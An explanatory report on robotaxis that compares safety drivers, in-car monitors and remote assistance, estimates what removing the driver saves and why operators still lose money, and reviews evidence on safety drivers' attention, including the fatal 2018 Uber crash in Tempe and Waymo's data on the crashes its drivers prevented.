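# Taking the safety driver out of robotaxis: cost, human oversight and the risk of death

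## What is a safety driver, and what changes when the driver is removed?

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by a computer system. In the early years of testing on American roads, each car carried a safety driver, a person paid to sit behind the wheel, watch the automated system and take over when needed. Some companies have since removed the safety driver. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and provided over 400,000 rides a week, with about 70 staff on duty at any time to help the cars remotely. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, and the carmaker Tesla have also run robotaxis with nobody behind the wheel.

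A company has to pay a safety driver in every car, so it has a financial reason to remove them. But the safety driver is also the person best placed to stop a collision as it develops, and remote staff mostly cannot do that. How much this matters depends first on what the car can do by itself.

### The automated driving system

The industry and its regulators take most of their vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016 from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task covers steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, responding to whatever appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other people. It does not include choosing the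 destination, so a passenger who types an address into an app is not driving.

A robotaxi's ADS works only inside its operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and hours it was designed for. One SAE example is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The manufacturer sets these limits, sometimes for business as well as technical reasons, and a regulator may then approve service within them.

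SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2 and 4 are relevant here. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a human remains the driver, watches the road throughout and corrects the system's mistakes. At Level 4 the ADS performs the whole driving task within its domain, as well as the "fallback", which is the response to a serious fault or to conditions outside the domain. Anyone on board is then a passenger, even in the driver's seat. In one SAE example that person is asleep when the motorway ends, and the ADS has to respond without their help.

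The fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a car that cannot or should not continue. The car often parks on the shoulder, but stopping in its own lane can also qualify. Some risk remains, because a stationary car in a live lane is an obstacle, and a move towards the kerb can do harm if the ADS has misjudged the scene. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2026), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, recounts how a Cruise car struck a woman and then dragged her underneath it in a movement that was supposed to make the scene safer.

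A Level 4 label describes what a manufacturer intended to build, and is not evidence that the car is ready to run without a safety driver. According to SAE International, no set of tests can conclusively establish a system's level, and a Level 4 system on trial remains Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and intervenes. The software may therefore be the same before and after the safety driver is removed.

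### Forms of human oversight

California's 2026 rules, set out in the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) *Order to Adopt*, define the safety driver's job. The test driver sits in the driver's seat, monitors the road, supervises the vehicle and its automated driving system (ADS), and must be able to take over at any time and perform the fallback immediately. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, supervision includes watching events around the car, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the ADS handles the situation. The driver must watch all of this even though most of the time they don't need to act. Each car also needs its own driver at all times, which *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020), a study of how to staff remote support centres, called inefficient at scale.

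A safety monitor is someone paid to ride in the car, but not behind the wheel, who can stop it but cannot drive it normally. Tesla has put staff in the front passenger seat of its robotaxis (TechYes, 2026). Staff in a following car instead drive behind the robotaxi and keep it in view.

People outside the car can help it in two ways, which public debate often confuses. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time over a data link, and can overrule the ADS. In remote assistance, the ADS keeps driving, but sends a request when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and a worker called a remote agent replies with information or advice. In one example from SAE International, a car has stopped for a large object in its lane, and the agent looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the ADS to proceed. In another, the agent supplies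 a path around unexpected roadworks, and the ADS drives along it.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, collects the answers that seven American companies gave the senator in early 2026 about their remote agents. Nearly all said that their agents advise but do not drive. Tesla said that its agents can also take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

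Koopman doubts that driving and assisting can be separated so clearly. He cites a Waymo agent who told a car in San Francisco that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and had a mishap with a crossing vehicle, but no one was seriously injured. Koopman argues that whoever decides to enter a junction against a red light would normally count as the driver, and he would use the word "driving" for all current remote assistance that involves moving the vehicle. The companies answer that the ADS can reject bad advice, but it does not always do so. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an agent.

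Koopman's argument is stronger on responsibility, since an agent's mistake can help to cause a crash. But the distinction is still important for preventing crashes, because an agent who only answers requests cannot brake for a danger that the ADS has missed.

| Form of oversight | Who notices a danger | Who can act | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The person at the wheel, and the ADS | Either; the person can brake and steer | About a second, if the person is alert |
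| Safety monitor | The person in another seat, and the ADS | Either; the person can only stop the car | About a second, plus any delay in the stop control |
| Following car | The ADS; staff behind, with a partly blocked view | The ADS; staff only if they have a remote stop control | Usually too late for a sudden hazard |
| Remote driving | A person watching video | That person, over a data link | Human reaction time plus signal delay; much longer if the person was not already watching |
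| Remote assistance | The ADS | The ADS, with advice if it has sent a request | Ten seconds or more for the human part |
| No human | The ADS | The ADS | At machine speed, if it detects the danger |

### A pedestrian two seconds ahead

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars two seconds, or 22 metres, ahead. Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs about 9 metres to stop. It covers the other 13 metres in 1.2 seconds, and everything from noticing the pedestrian to pressing the pedal has to happen in that time. If the pedestrian is two seconds ahead, the time available at any speed is 2 − *v*/2*a* seconds, which is 0.7 seconds at 40 mph and 1.7 seconds at 10 mph.

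A safety driver who reacts in one second stops the car about two metres short of the pedestrian, but one who takes a second and a half hits the pedestrian at about 15 mph. One second is a generous assumption because a safety driver, unlike an ordinary driver, has to judge whether the ADS is about to brake on its own. Waiting to find out uses up the spare stopping distance. Even so, an attentive safety driver can prevent this collision by braking or swerving.

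The safety monitor has nearly the same view as the safety driver but no steering wheel. If the monitor's control triggers full braking at once, the result could be close to the safety driver's. A control that only makes the car pull over would not help within two seconds.

Staff in a following car would probably not see the pedestrian in time, since the robotaxi blocks part of their view. They can help after a collision by calling an ambulance, holding back traffic and perhaps keeping the robotaxi from moving again.

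With remote driving, the signal has to travel both ways. Motional, one of the companies that answered Senator Markey, reported a delay of 300 milliseconds from car to agent and 80 milliseconds back. With a one-second reaction time, the brakes come on after 1.38 seconds, just under 0.2 seconds too late, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 12 mph. If the car had been travelling at 10 mph, the same remote driver would have stopped it in time, which supports a speed limit like Tesla's. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay is enough to make remote driving dangerous.

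All this assumes a remote driver who is already watching that car. A person who has to be called in must first drop another task, look at the scene, work out what is happening and choose a response. Koopman thinks the often-quoted figure of ten seconds may be enough for a driver who is mentally ready on an empty road. He would allow 45 seconds or a minute when the scene is chaotic, and he expects remote drivers to find it even harder, because they can't feel the car move and the video is often poor at night. At 25 mph, a car travels more than 110 metres in ten seconds, and the pedestrian was 22 metres away.

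Remote assistance therefore cannot prevent this collision. Waymo's 70 or so agents cannot continuously watch 3,000 vehicles, and their job does not require it. During those two seconds, only the ADS can brake, just as in a car with no human support. It may well brake sooner than any person would, because it does not have to move a foot to the pedal. The danger is that it fails to detect the pedestrian. Koopman considers detecting unfamiliar situations the first problem to solve, because a machine-learning system can be overconfident about a scene unlike anything in its training data. Nothing then triggers the system to slow down, and it does not request help.

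Remote agents are useful for slower decisions, once the car has stopped and needs guidance. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often try to reach a minimal risk condition if they cannot contact an agent in good time. That is sensible for a car stuck at a roadworks barrier, but it does not help a pedestrian the car is about to hit.

### From veto to approval

An attentive safety driver can override any manoeuvre as it happens, so nobody has to predict which one will go wrong. Once the driver is removed, people instead approve the system as a whole before the car goes into service and review incidents after they happen.

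California requires a manufacturer to test with a driver in the car, then without one, before starting commercial service, and sets minimum mileages along the way, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. The manufacturer must also describe its safety case, which the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the automated driving system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury ...". The description must include the company's procedures for investigating incidents and finding their root causes. The DMV can revoke the permit if testing or service poses an unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable", so officials who grant a permit accept some risk of death without having to state how large it is.

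This is why removing the driver delegates a lethal and irreversible risk. A car at ordinary city speed can kill a pedestrian, and no human can intervene in the two seconds that decide whether it does. Afterwards, an engineer can correct the software and a regulator can ground the fleet, which may prevent further deaths but can't undo the first. The people who approved the system judged how often such deaths were likely to happen, without considering that particular pedestrian or street.

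A taxi firm already hands the same risk to every driver it hires, and nobody sits beside the driver with a second brake pedal. Delegation alone therefore cannot show that driverless cars are a mistake; much depends on how often they crash compared with people. But errors can spread further in driverless cars. A tired taxi driver endangers the people near one car, while a fault in an ADS may be present in every car that runs the same software, though a repair may reach all of them too. Responsibility is also harder to place. A human driver who runs a red light is the obvious person to blame, but in Koopman's San Francisco case an agent gave the wrong colour and the system acted on it.

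The other reservation is that a safety driver's veto only works if the driver is paying attention. SAE International assigns roles according to the system's design, not the person's behaviour, so a driver who stops watching the road "still has the role of driver". The same holds for a safety driver who is looking at a phone. The car nominally has a human who can stop it within a second or so, but a pedestrian is no better protected than if the seat were empty.

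## Why could robotaxis not pay while a safety driver was on board?

A company pays its safety driver for the whole shift, including the hours when the car is empty or parked. Only miles with a paying rider bring in money, so the useful measure is what the driver costs for each of those miles:

driver cost per paid mile = hourly cost of the driver / (average speed × share of miles with a paying rider)

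The hourly cost covers wages and overheads such as payroll tax, paid leave and training. The average speed is the car's total miles divided by the driver's total hours, so traffic lights, charging and waits for the next booking lower it.

If a safety driver costs $32.50 an hour and the car averages 15 mph, the driver costs $2.17 per mile. If riders pay for 55% of the miles, that rises to $3.94 per paid mile.

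Published figures for the share of paid miles suggest a similar range. *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic*, a news article about a study of California's robotaxis, reports that Waymo cars at first had a passenger on board for 36% of their miles, and that the share later rose to around 56% and levelled off. The driver in the example would cost $6.02 per paid mile at 36% and $3.87 at 56%.

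*Regulating TNCs* (Li, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2019), a study of ride-hailing companies such as Uber, gives a sample New York ride of 7.5 miles in 30 minutes, or 15 mph. That speed leaves out the waits between rides. If the car averaged 12 mph over the whole shift, the cost would rise to $4.84 per paid mile. The study also reports that New York's 2018 pay rule guaranteed ride-hailing drivers at least $27.86 an hour, of which $17.22 was left after the costs of the car. The city treated $17.22 as the contractor's equivalent of a $15 minimum wage, because contractors pay extra payroll tax and get no paid leave. Even at $17.22 an hour, a safety driver would cost $2.05 per paid mile if the car averaged 15 mph and 56% of its miles were paid.

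Cruise's average fare would have paid for a safety driver for only a few miles. DSHR's Blog's *Robotaxi Economics* (2023), which draws on New York Times reporting, puts that fare at $10.50 in San Francisco. It would have covered a driver for 2.7 miles at $3.87 per paid mile, or 5.1 miles at $2.05, with nothing left for the car in either case.

### The same labour in a dearer car

A robotaxi with a safety driver saves no labour, because it needs one worker per car, as an ordinary taxi does. The company also has to recover the price of the sensors and computers from the same fare.

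A robotaxi company also usually has to pay for both the car and the safety driver while they are idle. A ride-hailing platform can pass the cost of idle time on to its drivers, who supply the cars and bear much of the financial risk. Platforms need spare cars to keep waits short, and Li and colleagues calculate that about 2,041 of New York's 5,089 ride-hailing vehicles were idle at any moment.

The cars were expensive too. DSHR's Blog lists prices of $150,000 to $200,000 for each of Cruise's converted Chevrolet Bolts and as much as $200,000 for a Waymo. Spread over five years at 7% interest, that is $100 to $134 a day per car. A $15,000 car would cost $10 a day on the same terms.

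Li and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a car with a safety driver would cost more than twice as much as a ride-hailing car. They put the cost of a New York ride-hailing driver and car at $55,000 a year for 2,000 hours. At $32.50 an hour, a safety driver would cost $65,000 for the same hours, and the car would add $37,000 to $49,000. Even without insurance, energy or support staff, the total is 1.8 to 2.1 times the ride-hailing cost, so the estimate looks about right. But the ratio is sensitive to pay, and falls to 1.3 if the safety driver earns New York's minimum rate and the car costs $37,000.

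Li and colleagues also cite early contracts for automated shuttles. Drive.ai charged $14,000 a month per vehicle and EasyMile charged more than $27,000, compared with roughly $4,400 for a ride-hailing driver with a car. Li and colleagues doubt that such prices could support a business outside a few subsidised niches. Arlington, Texas, paid a fifth of the bill for three shuttles, and a federal grant covered the rest.

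Testing raises the driver's cost per paid mile because test miles bring in no fares. At $2.17 a mile, a safety driver costs about $2.2 million over a million test miles. If a company drove one test mile for every mile in service, the share of paid miles would fall from 56% to 28%, and the driver would cost $7.74 per paid mile.

Running a robotaxi for longer hours spreads the cost of an expensive car over more rides, but it does not solve the problem, because every extra hour adds to the wage bill. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, told investors that human drivers "aren't working 20 hours a day, like a robotaxi could", as quoted in Wolf Street's *Full Commercialization of Robotaxis Arrives in San Francisco* (2023). But 20 hours a day is 140 hours a week, which takes three and a half full-time safety drivers per car.

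### The forecast of a dollar a mile

According to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis*, General Motors (GM), which owned Cruise, put the cost of ride-hailing at around $3 a mile, most of it for the driver, and expected it to fall to around $1 without one. Ride-hailing accounted for only 1% of miles travelled, but GM and Ford were counting on demand to rise sharply once the cost reached $1 or less.

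The $2 saving was reasonable, and it is close to the $2.05 calculated above from New York's minimum pay. The remaining dollar was the weak part of the forecast, because a company that removes the driver also has to pay for a more expensive car, support staff and years of engineering.

McKinsey, the consultancy, later estimated that a self-driving car in a typical American city with 1,000 of them in operation could cost $8.20 per mile in 2024, and that large-scale operation might reduce this to about $1.30 by 2035. These figures include miles driven empty. If riders paid for 56% of the miles, the costs would be $14.64 and $2.32 per paid mile. These are estimates for a model fleet, not figures from company accounts. On these estimates, even a car that never ran empty would still cost more than GM's dollar a mile in 2035.

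### The case that driverless taxis would still cost too much

Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the forecast before McKinsey's figures appeared. They asked whether a taxi with no driver on board could compete with the cost of owning a car, using data from San Francisco. Niedermeyer (2019), in *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis*, sets out their inputs:

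- $15,000 for the vehicle, which Nunes and Hernandez themselves called "unrealistically low"
- $250,000 for a medallion, the licence that a San Francisco taxi needs
- $9,600 a year for insurance
- $211,662 a year for staff who oversee the cars remotely
- 52% utilisation, the rate for existing taxis

On these assumptions, a driverless taxi costs between $1.58 and $6.01 a mile, compared with 72 cents for an owned car. A larger fleet spreads some of the costs over more cars, but expanding beyond about ten cars brings no further benefit.

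In the journal version, *Autonomous taxis & public health*, Nunes and Hernandez (2020) calculated what it would take to close the gap. With one rider at a time, utilisation would have to rise from 52% to 100% and profit fall from 27 to 17 cents a mile. A taxi cannot reach 100% because it has to drive to its next passenger. With shared rides, average occupancy would have to rise from 1.67 to 2.2 people, or to 2.92 if the company also cut fares to persuade strangers to share. Axios adds that, according to the pair, robotaxis could compete with older cars only if remote staff earned well below the minimum wage.

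Some of the model's inputs are out of date. Its figure for remote oversight equals $24.16 for every hour of the year, but Waymo now has about one agent on duty for every 43 cars. Niedermeyer expected supporters of robotaxis to call the medallion irrelevant as well. Yet even with the medallion included, Nunes and Hernandez underestimated robotaxis' capital costs. A medallion does not wear out, so at 7% interest it costs $17,500 a year, and the model's $15,000 car adds less than $4,000. A real $150,000 robotaxi costs almost $37,000 a year, more than the two together.

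Later evidence supports their utilisation figure of 52%. Waymo carries a passenger for 56% of its miles, which is not quite the same measure but is much closer to 52% than to 100%. Streetsblog SF (2026), reporting on the same California study, says that robotaxis spend as much time without passengers as normal taxis do.

The larger dispute is about what a robotaxi should be compared with. In the health-economics model in *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis*, an automated taxi costs $447,667 and a taxi with a human driver costs $570,032, although the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. An ordinary private car costs much less than either, at $286,146.

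Cost per mile also leaves out the time an owner spends driving, which Nunes and Hernandez accept is important. At 15 mph, a robotaxi charging $1 a mile costs $4.20 an hour more than driving one's own car at 72 cents a mile. Many people would pay that to read or sleep. At $1.58 a mile the difference is $12.90 an hour, and at $6.01 it is about $79. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, acknowledges that an older used car may be cheaper for a while than the same travel by robotaxi, though not everyone can afford to buy one.

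Nunes and Hernandez therefore have a good argument against GM's mass market, but not against a profitable taxi service, which only has to keep its costs below taxi fares. Their model also shows why removing the safety driver may not be enough to make a service profitable, since other costs can offset the saving.

### Was the driver the main cost?

The answer depends on whether the question is about the cost of running one more car or the company's total losses. The table shows one day's income and costs for a hypothetical car. It combines Cruise's average fare with 23 rides a day, the rate the Chinese company Pony.ai reported in Guangzhou in November 2025, according to Particle News. The figure for operations staff follows DSHR's Blog, which uses the 1.5 workers per vehicle that the New York Times reported for Cruise and assumes they earn as much as an Uber driver. The insurance figure comes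 from Nunes and Hernandez.

| Item | Assumption | Dollars per car per day |
|---|---|---|
| Income from fares | 23 rides at $10.50 | 242 |
| Safety driver | 20 hours at $32.50 | 650 |
| Car | $150,000–200,000 over five years at 7% | 100–134 |
| Operations staff | 1.5 people for 8 hours at $18 | 216 |
| Insurance | $9,600 a year | 26 |
| All GM spending on Cruise | $588 million a quarter over 400 cars | about 16,000 |

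The safety driver is the largest cost of running the car, at nearly two-thirds of the total. Even at New York's minimum rate of $17.22 an hour, the driver would account for half. In this example, the car loses at least $750 a day with a safety driver and still loses at least $100 without one, before counting energy, cleaning and depots.

Operations staff, who must still clean, charge and repair the cars, then become the biggest running cost. This figure is also the least certain, because the 1.5 workers may include everyone on the payroll, and not all of them work every day. Remote agents add a cost that depends on how many cars each agent can support.

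Removing the driver also makes idle time much cheaper. A parked robotaxi costs $4 to $6 an hour in capital, but about $37 with a paid driver inside. Cruise had 100 cars on San Francisco's streets by day and 300 at night, so many of its cars were unused for part of the day. Even without a driver, those cars had to earn back their price. George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* concluded that robotaxis' competitiveness would depend largely on utilisation and annual mileage.

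For the company as a whole, the safety driver was a minor expense. GM spent an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise in the year to late 2023. A safety driver in all 400 cars for 20 hours a day would have cost about $24 million a quarter, or 4% of that. Most of the money must have gone on other things, including engineering, new vehicles and expansion. Fares brought in very little by comparison. Richter's *Full Commercialization of Robotaxis Arrives in San Francisco* quotes Vogt as saying that Cruise gave over 10,000 rides a week in mid-2023. At $10.50 each, that many rides would bring in around $1.4 million a quarter.

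So GM could easily have afforded safety drivers for a fleet of 400 cars, but not for the business it was planning. The cost of drivers grows with every car, while development spending can stay much the same. Cruise's goal was $1 billion of revenue in 2025, which at $10.50 a ride means 95 million rides, or more than 11,000 cars each giving 23 rides a day. Safety drivers for those cars would have cost about $2.7 billion a year at 20 hours a day.

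McKinsey's forecasts show the same shift. If its cost figure for 2024 and its forecast for 2035 both exclude a safety driver, a driver at $2.17 a mile would account for about a fifth of the total cost in 2024 and more than three-fifths in 2035.

### Profits after the driver has gone

Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of Other Bets, a division that also includes some of its other young businesses. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, or $5.50 for every dollar of revenue. A year earlier the loss was $1.43 billion, according to 商傳媒's *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (2026). Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October to expand.

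These accounts show how large the costs are that remain without a safety driver. Safety drivers in 3,000 cars for 20 hours a day would cost about $177 million a quarter, which is nearly half of the division's revenue but less than a tenth of its loss. The accounts do not give the profit or loss on a Waymo ride, because the division includes several businesses and Waymo is spending heavily on new cities.

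In November 2025 Pony.ai announced that its newest robotaxis had broken even per car in Guangzhou, based on two weeks of commercial service. 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026) reports that they later broke even in Shenzhen too, and that the company had cut the cost of its self-driving equipment by 70%. But breaking even per car is the company's own measure, and 虎嗅网 points out that it leaves out the costs of central research, launches in new cities and expansion abroad.

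Pony AI Inc. (2026) reports in its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, that the insurance premium for each of these cars also fell, to about 40% of that for a taxi with a human driver, from about 50% in 2025. This suggests that insurers expect lower claims from the driverless cars, but premiums are not a direct measure of deaths.

The company as a whole still loses money. 凤凰网's *昔日明星科技股，跌掉四分之三* (2026) reports that Pony.ai made a gross profit of $7.91 million in the quarter across all its businesses, which include automated trucks. Its operating expenses were $76.64 million, including $60.06 million for research and development. Gross profit would have to grow almost tenfold to cover those expenses. Robotaxi revenue rose 165% in a year to $17.76 million, but that includes cars delivered to partners as well as fares. The quarterly operating loss barely changed over the same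 year, from $69.7 million to $68.7 million.

WeRide, another Chinese operator, also made a loss in the same quarter, although its revenue rose 88% to 322 million yuan, according to 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026).

Removing the safety driver is therefore not enough to make a robotaxi company profitable. Pony.ai's results suggest that a car without a safety driver can cover its own costs in a busy city if its equipment is cheap and it gives many rides a day. The company then needs enough of those cars to pay for development, and building such a fleet is slow. BCG, another consultancy, estimates that a robotaxi service needs at least three years to cover a third of its target area in a typical American city.

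Without a subsidy, a robotaxi business that charges ordinary taxi fares can cover its costs only if it removes the safety driver. If it keeps the driver, it pays as much for labour as a taxi company and more for its cars, so its losses increase as it grows. It could avoid these losses only with a subsidy, as in Arlington, or with passengers who will pay extra to ride in an automated car with someone at the wheel. Cheaper sensors would help, but even free ones would only bring its costs down to those of an ordinary taxi. These calculations leave out the cost of any crashes that a safety driver would have prevented.

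## How well did safety drivers prevent crashes?

Safety drivers rarely have a crash to prevent. Waymo's safety drivers covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) gives the company's own estimate that 27 of their takeovers averted contact with another road user, or one for every 226,000 miles. A driver working 2,000 hours a year at an average of 15 mph would need seven and a half years to cover that distance, and would have to stay alert throughout.

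### Why attention fades

Psychologists have studied this kind of work since they tested radar operators in the 1940s. People who watch for rare signals miss more of them as time passes. According to *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for the same decline in a simulated automated car. Participants watched the road for 40 minutes for hazards that the automation might miss. According to the radio station KTTZ, the hazards in Greenlee's simulator experiments were cars at junctions that had stopped partly in the participant's lane, which participants had to tell apart from cars that had stopped safely. Participants detected hazards much less often as the drive went on, and they reacted more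 slowly. They also found the work demanding and stressful. In a follow-up study, accuracy fell by 7 to 21% over 40 minutes, according to New Atlas. The participants were not professional safety drivers, but they had a much shorter shift and far more hazards to help them stay alert.

*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) cites research suggesting that drivers also pay less attention as they gain confidence in an automated vehicle. Experiencing a failure may make them more attentive only temporarily. In a simulator study by Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), *How Can I Trust You?*, participants' trust dropped immediately when the automation failed but later recovered fully.

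Even a driver who is looking at the road may not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes test-track experiments in which 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and 21 drivers crashed with their eyes on the object. The researchers had explicitly warned some drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither measure prevented these crashes. Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed, apparently because they expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

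### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments in which 4,556 participants took over from an automated car. The experiments measured the time from an alarm or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, and the means for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer, and those who had already done one takeover responded a second faster.

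In urgent situations, participants took 2.25 seconds on average to respond. A car at 25 mph travels 25 metres in that time, and the pedestrian in the earlier example was 22 metres away. But nearly all the experiments used simulators, the participants had their hands and feet off the controls, and most had another task to do. A safety driver whose hands are near the wheel should be faster. In one experiment, participants who only had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. So one second is a fair assumption for a driver who is watching and ready, but far too short for one who is not.

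### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph with one safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

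| Seconds before impact | How the ADS classified Herzberg | Where the ADS expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere; stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere at first, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere at first, then along the next lane |
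| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere; partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The ADS detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it never calculated that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not included jaywalking among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian.

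The ADS detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, and it relied on the safety driver to step in. The car gave Vasquez no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the ADS still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would avoid a collision altogether. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39.

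Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that braking switched on, assuming perfect sensors. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before hitting her in the other three.

That left Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only after it.

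An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death. Street lights lit the road, and in a re-enactment a police officer could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time. That estimate looks cautious, since the stopping-distance formula used earlier allows about 2.7 seconds.

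Five months earlier, the car would have had a second operator in the passenger seat, recording the system's behaviour on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber gave that job to the driver as well, with a tablet to make the recording easier. It told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars. The second operator had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the driver to do the job properly. Working alone, the driver sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

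Uber did little to make up for this. Drivers could work for four and a half hours before a compulsory break. A camera faced the driver, but managers rarely checked the videos, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Vasquez had never received a reprimand and had won a performance award. She had completed the same route 73 times with the ADS driving, and such uneventful experience encourages a driver to stop watching. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time.

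### Who took the blame

Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human overseer can take the blame for what an automated system did, even if they had little control over it, and so protect the company that built it.

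*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence that the public assigns blame in this way. In the study, 250 people read about a partially automated car that suddenly hands control to its driver, who fails to prevent a crash. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver, and the car about 65 points less. They accepted that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but did not shift blame to the manufacturer as a result. They also blamed drivers about as much for letting their minds wander as for choosing to do something else.

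Vasquez is an awkward example of a moral crumple zone because she had time to brake and broke a clear rule by watching her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes. Uber relied on the safety driver to brake in some emergencies when its software would not, yet it removed her colleague from the car and seldom checked whether she was watching the road. The moral crumple zone argument is a strong criticism of prosecuting only Vasquez, but it is less convincing as a defence of what she did.

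### Crashes that safety drivers prevented

The Phoenix figures show safety drivers doing much better. After each takeover, Waymo simulated what the car would have done if the safety driver had not intervened, using that day's software. If the car's simulated path crossed another road user's, a model of human reactions estimated whether that person would have braked or swerved in time. In these simulations, more than 99.9% of takeovers were found not to have prevented any contact.

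By Schwall and colleagues' counts, safety drivers prevented 27 of the 46 contacts that would otherwise have happened, or 59%. The other 19 happened with a safety driver on board. In at least 13 of those, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, which a safety driver can do little about.

Safety drivers did even better at preventing serious crashes. Seven events with a safety driver on board either set off an airbag or would have done so without a takeover, and in five of them the takeover prevented this. In one of the five, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo brakes to a stop and the other car hits it at 29 mph. In the simulation of another, a lorry runs a stop sign and the Waymo slows only from 44 to 31 mph before they collide. The other driver had broken the rules in both cases, but a safety driver could still prevent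 the crash.

At the $2.17 a mile calculated earlier, safety drivers for 6.1 million miles would cost about $13 million. That comes to $490,000 for each contact prevented, or $2.6 million for each airbag-level crash. Waymo expected none of these events to cause severe injuries. The cost per prevented crash rises as the software improves, because the driver has fewer crashes left to prevent and is probably less attentive. However, each takeover gave Waymo's engineers a new case on which to test the software, which may have prevented later crashes.

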